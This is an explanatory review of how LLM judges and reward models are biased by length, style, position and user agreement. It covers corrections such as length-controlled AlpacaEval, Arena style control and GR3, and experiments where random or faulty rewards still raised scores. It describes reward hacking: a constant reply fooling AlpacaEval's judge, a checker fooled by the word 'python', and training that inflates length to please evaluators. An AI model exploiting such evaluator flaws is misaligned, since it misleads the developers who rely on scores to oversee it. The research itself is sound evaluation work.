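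The reward models scored well below chance on the adversarial pairs, so some feature of the worse responses was leading the models to prefer them. GPT-4 was about four points less accurate when asked to reason before deciding than when given the same prompt without reasoning. Zeng and colleagues found that the written reasoning often favoured the better-looking response even more.

These scores do not show how often an evaluator would make such mistakes in ordinary use. The researchers kept the pairs that fooled ChatGPT, so low scores for ChatGPT and similar models partly result from this selection.

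A conflict set can also contain its own shortcut. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, report that always choosing the shorter response gets 79.9% of LLMBar's adversarial pairs right, only a few points below GPT-4 with its best prompt. A judge biased towards short responses would therefore look excellent. A safer design also includes pairs where the better response is longer and compares accuracy on the two groups, as the RewardBench test of GPT-6 did.

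Conflict sets remain difficult for many open-weight judges. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's study, 50 such judges averaged 45.6% on the adversarial pairs, judging each pair in both orders. This group did not include the strongest commercial models.

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests reward models on subtle differences in content and on resistance to style. It evaluated nearly 40 reward models, and even the best struggled to beat chance when style interfered. By 2026, several judges could match its labels almost perfectly, after Cao and colleagues had them compare the responses attribute by attribute and fitted the attributes' weights to those same labels. Cao and colleagues explain the near-perfect results by the clear style differences between the responses. An evaluator that has learned from some of the labels can use those differences as a shortcut to predict the rest.

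The pairs in *JudgeBench*, by contrast, are balanced for length, so length doesn't indicate which answer is correct. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), GPT-4o was only slightly better than chance on its 350 pairs, and reward models scored 59% to 64%. Mukherjee and Sitaram's 50 judges averaged 54.5%. A low score shows that a judge cannot recognize the correct answer, but not that a preference for length misled it.

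### Looking inside the judge

With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine the numbers it computes before it gives a verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the human label from these internal numbers without changing the judge. They trained it on some of a benchmark's pairs and tested it on others. These are the average results for 50 judges on LLMBar's adversarial pairs:

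| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, both orders combined | 45.6% |
| Shorter response | 79.9% |
| Probe | 84.6% |
| Probe with surface features removed | 68.6% |
| Probe with surface features removed, trained on shuffled labels | 50.7% |

The probe did far better than the judges' verdicts, but it may have mainly learned that shorter responses win. So the researchers used regression to remove nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, from the internal numbers. The probe still reached 68.6%. They also trained a probe on randomly shuffled labels, to check that a classifier with so many inputs doesn't score well by accident. That probe scored about 50%, as expected.

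Mukherjee and Sitaram conclude that a judge can give a wrong verdict while its internal numbers still contain the information needed for the right one. They note that the presence of this information doesn't show that the judge uses it.

The probe may have relied on another shortcut. In the largest group of adversarial pairs, a weak model wrote the better response and a stronger writer wrote the worse one. A probe could learn to recognize the weak model's writing, which nine surface features may not fully describe. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this, because it breaks the link between the labels and every cue, shallow or not. On JudgeBench, where one model writes both responses, the probe scored 54.8% and the judges' verdicts scored 54.5%. The probe's low score fits this explanation, although JudgeBench's questions may be too hard for these judges.

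Changing a judge's internal numbers gives better evidence about which cues it uses. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to length and removed it while the judges were running. Their measure of length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, so length had been influencing the verdicts. But the judges agreed with the human labels no more often than before.

The verdicts were also only 48.2% accurate on a subset of LLMBar where length favoured neither answer. These judges are biased towards length, but the bias does not explain most of their errors on LLMBar. Other cues, such as a polished tone, may have misled them, or they may have been unable to tell which response followed the instruction.

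The researchers also traced part of the judges' position bias to a few model components called attention heads. Switching off these heads reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off randomly chosen heads reduced it by about 3%. Such tests require access to the model's internals, so outside researchers cannot run them on most commercial judges.

### Biases that persist in strong reward models

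Recent reward models still have several biases that cause errors. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models, including the leader on RewardBench 2 at the time, and an older one based on the language model DeBERTa.

One test for length bias used school mathematics problems with three answers each. The correct answer averaged 171 words, the incorrect one 184, and a longer version of the correct one 477. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long. The DeBERTa model preferred the correct answer more often when it was long. Several of the newer models preferred it less often when it was long, and sometimes preferred the shorter incorrect answer.

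The newer models' developers selected training data to reduce the preference for length, and may have overcorrected. However, an 8-billion-parameter language model wrote the longer answers, so some may contain new mistakes that deserve a lower score.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was one of the models that penalized long answers, but its scores correlated positively with length in the check by Yin and colleagues. Both results can be true because longer responses in ordinary data may be better on average, even though the model lowers an answer's score for extra words when its correctness stays the same. The correlation alone would have suggested a bias toward long answers.

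The reward models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the confident one higher.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues had the user suggest an answer. They used only questions that the reward model had got right without a suggestion, and measured how often it preferred the answer that agreed with the user:

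| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

A perfect model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. For the four newer models, the first column is strong evidence of harm, because each had picked the right answer before the user made a suggestion. The DeBERTa model's results are harder to interpret. It agreed with right suggestions slightly less often than with wrong ones, so many of its choices may have been lucky guesses that any change to the prompt would alter.

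Fein and colleagues also found that all five reward models favoured answers in certain positions, and that their scores correlated with how typical a response was of particular language models' writing. These correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. They are weaker evidence of a harmful bias than the sycophancy results, because the researchers did not hold quality constant and some models' typical responses may be better.

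## Can the effect of length and style be removed from the scores?

The regressions in the previous section measured how strongly length or formatting sways a judge. Researchers can also subtract that effect from the judge's scores. They then use length as a control variable, to estimate the part of the score they want to remove, rather than as a baseline to compare with the judge.

Two well-known leaderboards have published scores corrected in this way, and similar methods exist for reward models. The corrections reduce how much padding raises a score. But they can't show how much of the preference for longer responses was deserved, and some remove the effect of quality along with the bias.

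### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval's original score is a win rate, the judge's average probability of preferring a system's response to the reference model's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that this score was easy to inflate. Telling GPT-4 Turbo, the reference model, to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary responses from 50% to 64%, while telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 23%.

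To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the system) = logistic(model term + length term + difficulty term)

model term = θₘ − θᵦ

length term = φ × tanh(d / s)

difficulty term = (ψₘ − ψᵦ) × γ

The Bradley-Terry formula uses the same logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The subscripts m and b refer to the system and the reference model, and θ is the general strength of each. In the length term, d is the system's response length minus the reference model's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ measures how much length matters for this system. The tanh function flattens large differences, so a difference of two standard deviations counts as 0.96 and a difference of one as 0.76. In the difficulty term, γ is how hard the instruction is for the reference model, and ψ is how much that difficulty affects each system.

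Dubois and colleagues estimate γ once, from all the systems together, and fit the other numbers separately for each system, so adding a new system doesn't change the scores of the old ones.

The length-controlled win rate comes from the same formula without the length term. It estimates how often the system would win if its responses were as long as the reference model's.

For example, suppose a system has a model term of −0.4, a φ of 1 and a difficulty term of zero. Half of its responses are as long as the reference model's and half are 400 words longer, which makes s 200 words. For the first half, the predicted chance of winning is logistic(−0.4), or 40%. For the second half, the length term adds tanh(2), or 0.96, which raises the chance to logistic(0.56), or 64%. The ordinary win rate is the average, 52%. Without the length term, the chance is 40% for every response, so the system goes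 from slightly better than the reference model to clearly worse.

On the real leaderboard, the correction made the scores depend much less on how the researchers had worded the prompt:

| System | Concise | Concise, controlled | Standard | Standard, controlled | Detailed | Detailed, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
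| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

Systems with short responses gained most. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose responses averaged 1,140 characters compared with 2,049 for the reference model, rose 20 places. The prompt still has some effect on the scores, notably for Claude 2.1, but a detailed response may deserve a somewhat higher score.

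Dubois and colleagues also compared the ranking with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. Across 38 systems, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With so few systems, the evidence for an improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

The size of the improvement also depends on which human ranking is used. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, repeated the comparison with an Arena ranking from August 2024 that covered more systems, and the correlation rose only from 0.944 to 0.953. With a length-adjusted version of that ranking, it rose from 0.917 to 0.969. This makes sense if Arena's voters also favour longer responses, because removing the effect of length from only one of two rankings can lower their correlation.

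A system can also exploit the regression by cutting its bad responses down to a few characters. The regression then attributes their poor results to length and corrects for it. Dubois and colleagues raised the score of deliberately spoiled GPT-4 outputs from 3.7% to 25.9% in this way. They then added a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data strongly support a large value. This lowered the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

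### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* applied the same idea to human votes. Arena already ranked models with a Bradley-Terry regression, which estimates each model's strength. To this regression, LMSYS added the differences between the two responses in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages.

Each difference is relative to the total for the two responses: (A − B) / (A + B). Responses of 520 and 500 tokens therefore differ by 0.02, and responses of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS then normalized these values so that the coefficients could be compared:

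| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalizing gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, being one standard deviation longer raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 56% when the two models are equally strong. The same difference in lists raises it to less than 51%. Lists seem to matter more when the regression leaves out length, probably because responses with lists also tend to be longer.

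Controlling for these features moved some models a long way. The table gives their places in the overall ranking, in which models can share a place:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

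LMSYS lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change with the full control. It rose from fourth to third on hard prompts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first on them.

The case for the correction is weaker on Arena than on AlpacaEval. An AI judge stands in for people, so it is an error if the judge favors length more than they do. Arena's votes are the human preferences themselves, and a reader may reasonably prefer a well-formatted answer. LMSYS acknowledges that what counts as a confounder partly depends on interpretation. It also points out that working through a problem step by step can make a response both longer and better, and the regression then attributes some of the improvement to length. The controlled ranking isn't simply a more accurate version of the original, though it is useful for someone who cares only about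 content.

The leaderboard is now called Arena, and its website still hosts the explanation by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They call style control a first step and plan randomized trials of length and formatting. They don't say which ranking the site displays by default. Style control moved Grok-2 mini by 12 places, so anyone quoting an Arena rank should state whether it was applied.

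### Subtracting length from a reward model's scores

Both leaderboard methods work only if we know which system wrote each response. A reward model in ordinary use is given only a prompt and a response, so Huang and colleagues use a different correction. They treat each score as the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus, they fit a local regression, which predicts the score at each length mainly from responses of similar length. They then subtract this prediction from the actual score.

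Suppose a 300-word response scores 2.5 and a 100-word response scores 2.0. If responses of about 300 words score 1.8 on average and those of about 100 words score 1.0, subtracting these averages gives adjusted scores of 0.7 and 1.0, so the shorter response now scores higher.

The method needs no new labels or training, and it adjusts 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models on RewardBench, accuracy rose by 3.1 percentage points on average, with changes ranging from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 9.2. The average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

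A much simpler correction, subtracting 0.001 points per character from every score, raised accuracy by 2.2 points, about 70% of the gain from local regression. But reward models use different scales, so a penalty that suits one model can be far too small for another. For one reward model, this penalty did not change the ranking of systems on AlpacaEval.

Local regression relies on the assumption that average quality is the same at every response length. RewardBench roughly meets this condition, since the longer response was preferred in about half of the sampled pairs described earlier. On data where longer responses really are better, the method would also subtract some of the score that reflects their quality. Huang and colleagues therefore offer a setting that removes only part of the estimated bonus, but the user has to decide how much.

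### Removing length during training

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, correct for length while training the reward model. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small second network to predict its scores from length alone. In the last stage, they continue training the reward model on preferences, with an added penalty if its scores correlate with the second network's predictions. They alternate between training the two networks, eight steps at a time.

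The second network can fit a curve instead of a straight line. In one run, scores rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off, so a fixed penalty per word would have been too small for short responses and too large for long ones.

Zhao and colleagues report accuracy separately for pairs in which the preferred response is longer, which make up 58% of the test set, and pairs in which it is shorter:

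| Reward model | All pairs | Preferred response longer | Preferred response shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bias fitting | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, bias fitting | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The corrected models are much more balanced between longer and shorter responses, but no better overall. Zhao and colleagues argue that the accuracy lost on longer responses had come from a shortcut, not good judgement. Some of it surely had, since the length rule gets every pair in that column right, but these figures don't show how much.

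In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) try to separate the two by changing the training data. When a reward model prefers a long response to a short one, they use GPT-4o mini to write several versions of a response that keep its meaning but change its length. They count the pair as length-biased if more than half of these changes reverse the model's preference. By this test, 47% of 49,861 pairs were length-biased.

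They then retrained the reward model on two kinds of pairs. In the first, the long response is cut to the length of the short one, and the originally short one now counts as better. In the second, both responses are the same length, but one has worse content, for example because GPT-4o mini removed details or changed facts.

After retraining, the model's accuracy rose from 25% to 49% on Arena pairs in which people had chosen a clearly shorter response, and from 49% to 51% on RewardBench. Chance is 50% on both, so the model had stopped favouring long responses but showed little ability to recognize good ones.

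Even so, a language model trained with it did better on AlpacaEval than one trained with the original reward model. The length-controlled win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2% and the ordinary win rate from 28.5% to 32.6%, while responses became about 45% shorter. The rise in the ordinary win rate is more convincing, because the length-controlled rate compensates for short responses and so tends to favour a method that shortens them.

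### Longer responses can contain more

All these methods risk discarding something that people value, because a longer response often covers more of the question.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) divides a response's quality into two parts. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which usually grows with length. The paper's experiments showed that the judge's preferences didn't depend on length alone. The judge preferred GPT-4's original responses to versions that contained the same text three times, but it also preferred detailed responses to ordinary ones, and ordinary ones to concise ones.

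Their alternative to a statistical correction is to compare responses of similar length. GPT-4 wrote reference answers in five length ranges, from under 200 words to between 800 and 1,000, and each response competes with a reference from its own range. They tested this on GPT-4 with three different prompts and also collected human judgments. These are the win rates:

| Prompt | People | Judge | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched lengths | Judge, matched lengths |
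|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Length control estimates what would happen if the responses were equally long, so the human figures for matched lengths are a fairer target than those in the first column, where people saw responses of different lengths. Hu and colleagues use the first column and conclude that length control is unreliable, because its figures are 7 to 24 points away from the human ones. With matched lengths, the gaps are 2 to 10 points. Even this comparison isn't exact, because the references were matched to the length of the tested response, not the other way round.

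The largest remaining gap is in the last row, where people preferred the responses 59% of the time even at similar lengths, but the length-controlled figure was 49%. The correction seems to have removed some of the effect of real quality.

### Letting the prompt decide

One reply to this objection is to keep the effect of length where the prompt calls for it. A user may want several paragraphs for a simple explanation of a complicated subject, but probably only one sentence on what makes garlic taste hot. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that produces separate scores for quality and length, with a third component that uses the prompt to set how much the length score counts.

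On WebGPT, this raised accuracy from the ordinary reward model's 62.2% to 63.2%. Two methods that suppress length for every prompt lowered it to 59.1% and 57.9%. The one-point gain could be due to chance, but the drops are consistent with the loss of accuracy that Singhal and colleagues found after balancing their training data.

It is less clear that the model has learned which prompts need long answers. Bu and colleagues divided the test pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses, not by examining the prompts. Questions from several Reddit forums provide more direct evidence. The model relied more on length in the forums where human ratings followed length more closely.

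### What happens when the correction is too strong

A test from September 2026 shows that a crude correction for length can go badly wrong. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 preference pairs. Their method, patterning, estimates how each training pair affects accuracy on RM-Bench and reweights the pairs accordingly. For comparison, they also set the weights by length alone, lowering them for pairs where the preferred response was longer and raising them where it was shorter.

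RM-Bench calls a pair easy if the correct response has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong response is the more elaborate one. These results come from single training runs:

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

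Weighting by length raised accuracy on hard pairs by 30 points and lowered it on easy pairs by 41. The reward model's bias towards long, formatted responses had become a bias towards short, plain ones. A developer who looked only at the hard pairs would have seen a large improvement and missed the new bias. On normal pairs, where style gives no help, accuracy was slightly lower than before.

The correction was unusually harsh. Its formula gives a negative weight to many pairs in which the preferred response is much longer. Wang and colleagues handle negative weights by swapping the labels, which trains the model to prefer the rejected response. They set the correction's strength to match the spread of their own weights, and note that a tuned version might find a better balance. The test therefore doesn't show that patterning, which took about 2,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, beats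 every simple length correction.

Patterning itself did some of the same damage. RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right response answers the question, and the wrong one refuses, usually briefly. On the easy pairs of this kind, average accuracy over five runs fell from 96% to 52%. The researchers traced most of the fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal. Patterning had given these pairs low or negative weights. Restoring their normal weights raised accuracy to 83% without reducing the gain on hard pairs.

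### Cues that nobody listed

A correction covers only the cues that someone has thought of and can measure. Adding another measurable cue is easy. Dubois and colleagues suggest including lists in their regression, and Huang and colleagues adapted their correction to count headers, lists and bold text, which raised accuracy on RewardBench by 1.9 points. But a confident tone or agreement with the user's opinion is harder to measure than length. A high score after correction also doesn't guarantee that the responses address the questions. In 2024, researchers found that a constant reply unrelated to the question could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval.

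## What must a reward model beat when it is used for training or selection?

The constant reply that scored highly with AlpacaEval's judge came from a deliberate search for text that the judge would overrate. Training and best-of-N sampling are similar searches, because both favour whatever the evaluator scores highest. An evaluator's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a poor guide to how well it will score the outputs that these searches find.

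Suppose 2% of a model's responses have a flaw that leads a reward model to score them above every sound response. Only about 4% of random pairs contain one flawed and one sound response, so the flaw lowers pairwise accuracy by at most four points. But best-of-N sampling returns a flawed response whenever the pool contains one, which happens 28% of the time with 16 responses and 73% of the time with 64.

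A flawed reward model can do more damage in training than in selection, because training makes the flawed responses more common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an arithmetic experiment in which a faulty answer checker also accepted any response containing the word "python". A model trained with the correct checker reached 85.6% accuracy, while one trained with the faulty checker reached 0.6%.

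The survey also gives examples of evaluators whose accuracy did not match how much they helped in training. One answer checker was far more accurate than a rule-based one, but using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. A checklist judge did worse than specialized reward models on RewardBench, but training with it produced better models.

An evaluator therefore needs a control that matches how it is used. For training, the obvious control is a second run in which the reward carries no information.

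### Training on coin tosses

Developers often train models on mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this reward with progressively worse ones. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, and tested it on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Before training, it solved 49.4% of them.

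| Responses that get the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Same answer as the starting model's most common one | 27.1 |
| Same answer as a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Chosen by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced 74% of the gain from correct rewards. Rewarding only wrong answers produced a larger gain than the coin toss, so anyone who compared that run only with the starting model would have called it a success.

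The effect was much weaker elsewhere. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards clearly did better than the others, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Llama and OLMo2 models mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse.

The improvement from rewards assigned by coin toss is surprising. GRPO compares each reward with the average for its group, so random rewards are as likely to lower a correct response's probability as to raise it, and these effects average to zero. The improvement must have some other source, and researchers have proposed several.

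### Clipping and the Python habit

Clipping in GRPO limits how much one update can change each token's probability. With a 20% limit, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Shao and colleagues argue that this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to write Python code in its solutions, although it cannot run it. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the steady improvement disappeared, and results from separate runs rose or fell by chance. In a February 2026 revision, they attribute the steady improvement to clipping and warn that such gains need not reflect any real improvement in capability.

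Making every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python" had a similar effect without any training. It raised the score from 49.4% to 64.4%, which is 15 of the 21.4 points. The same opening cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so solving problems with Python helps only a model that is good at it.

The Python habit cannot fully explain the gains, however. When Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the model gained as much on MATH-500 as it had without that condition.

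### Had the model seen the test?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data contained the test questions, so they gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and got the answer right in 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench, Qwen reproduced none of the problems.

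Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems from random numbers, so no model could have memorized them. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

They also questioned the starting score. Qwen's base models do much worse when the prompt uses the official chat template, the markup that separates the user's message from the reply. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly criticize several papers on reinforcement learning, and argue that training should at least beat few-shot prompting, which adds a few worked examples to the prompt.

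Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. As Qwen was trained with wrong labels, it became more confident of the answers to MATH-500 problems but less able to predict the text of the problems and answers together. Llama became less confident of both. They traced the recall to a few of Qwen's middle layers, where scaling particular neurons raised or lowered its performance on contaminated questions.

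This is good evidence that something specific happens in Qwen, but the analysis partly assumes its conclusion. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A model that had learned to apply a real skill more consistently would also get some questions right that it had previously got wrong. The comparisons with Llama and LiveMathBench are more convincing because they do not depend on this definition.

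### Strong models and narrow prompts

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards also helped some Llama and QwQ models. Contamination of Qwen cannot explain those gains. They also calculated an upper limit on the effect of clipping under random rewards and concluded that the effect is too small to teach the model anything. By their analysis, clipping mainly makes the model's output less varied, which does not reliably improve it.

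They attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model. When a model is usually right, a coin toss rewards few wrong responses, so random rewards do the model less harm and are more likely to improve it.

The effect of random rewards also depends on the training questions. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 general chat prompts. Training on the mathematics problems reproduced the original gains. With the chat prompts, the model barely improved on MATH and got worse on AMC, another set of competition problems.

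The same treatment made OLMo 3 much worse at mathematics. After training with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems, its score on school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction following dropped by only two or three points. Clay and colleagues think that narrow training makes a model more certain of the answers it already tends to give, which helps if those answers are right and hurts if they are wrong. But their narrow and broad prompt sets also differ in size, so repetition may explain some of the difference.

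### Random rewards on new problems

The most recent evidence is from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used newly generated arithmetic word problems and trained saved copies of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its development.

Copies of the model saved early in pre-training, the long first phase on general text, learned almost nothing, even from correct rewards. By the end of that phase, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by 4.3. Early in a second phase with more specialized data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%. Leaked answers can't explain this gain, because the problems were new.

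Mao and colleagues also tested the explanation based on the model's strength. They trained a copy from the end of pre-training and one from early in the second phase on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, so the number of rewarded wrong responses was the same for both. The later copy still gained more. It gained 4.5 points with one set of responses and 13.7 with the other, while the earlier copy gained 0.6 and 2.9.

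In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem, scores on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in some runs. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. They conclude that random rewards can bring out an ability the model already has but uses unreliably, though they acknowledge that the model may only be learning a better way of producing its answers.

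The gains from random rewards varied widely. Four of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average gain ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and those four produced most of the gain. Across twelve copies from the second phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from an 11.8-point loss to the 26.8-point gain, and only three copies gained more than 10 points. These results agree with the unstable training that Wu and colleagues saw on random arithmetic more closely than the two papers' conclusions might suggest.

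Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved. Memorized questions probably account for a good part of the 21.4-point gain on MATH-500, since Qwen can complete many of the benchmark's questions from a fragment, but they cannot explain the effect in general. Under all the explanations, the improvement came from the starting model and the training procedure, because a coin toss contains no information about mathematics.

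### Reporting gains from a new reward

Anyone who reports that a new reward improved a model should therefore also report a run with random rewards. In the original experiment, correct rewards raised the MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, which was 7.7 points more than random rewards did. If the test is contaminated, even this comparison can hide much of what a model learns from correct rewards.

The run with random rewards should use the same prompts, number of steps and algorithm settings as the run it is compared with, because the dispute shows that each can change the result. To create random rewards from a reward model, a developer could shuffle its scores among the responses to each prompt, which keeps the spread of the scores but removes their connection to quality. A constant reward wouldn't work as a baseline for GRPO, which learns nothing when every response in a group gets the same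 reward.

A single run of the random baseline is not enough when results vary as much as they did for Mao and colleagues. The comparison should also include a second family of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. The survey also recommends using a format-only reward as a control and testing on questions newer than the model. The starting score should be measured with the best simple prompt. Otherwise, the gain may include points that changing the prompt alone would have produced.

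### Chat training at constant length

For open-ended chat, a random reward is a weak control because a learned reward could beat it just by teaching the model to write more. In the 2023 experiments described earlier, a reward based only on length did about as well as a learned one. It therefore helps to check whether the gain remains when responses are the same length.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two Qwen3 models on chat prompts with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. This reward model's scores depended only moderately on length in the *PiKa* check, and it gave lower scores to some wordy mathematics answers. Training with it still roughly doubled response length, so its behaviour on a fixed set of responses was a poor guide to this effect.

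Their remedy, called GR3, multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks as the response gets longer:

adjusted reward = R / (1 + α × length / average length)

R is the original reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the average covers the responses to the same prompt. Many earlier methods subtract a length penalty instead, so a model can raise its reward by writing something short and useless. With multiplication, a response with a reward near zero gains almost nothing by being short.

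For chat, α was only 0.00133. If two responses of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens both have a reward of 0.9, their adjusted rewards are 0.8992 and 0.8984. This small difference can still matter because GRPO rescales the differences within each group, so training favors the shorter response when two are about equally good.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Tokens |
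|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Arena-Hard uses an AI judge to compare responses to difficult user prompts, and the scores here are not corrected for length. GR3 raised Qwen3-8B's score by 15.6 points while the average response grew by seven tokens. Qwen3-8B must therefore have learned something besides length from the reward model, and the extra 1,165 tokens from standard training did not improve the judge's score.

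Whether standard training appeared to improve Qwen3-4B depended on the benchmark. Training raised the model's Arena-Hard score by 19 points but lowered its length-controlled AlpacaEval score by 6 points. A developer who reported only one of these scores would have left out the opposite result.

AI judges gave both sets of scores, and the judges and the reward model may share preferences that people do not have. The comparison also has no run with a random or length-only reward, so it does not show how much of the 15.6 points depended on the reward model's judgement.

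Responses can get longer even when the reward comes from checking answers. Standard training of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model left its MATH-500 score at 92.1% while its responses grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens. With GR3, the model scored 94.0% using 1,764 tokens.

### Majority vote against best-of-N

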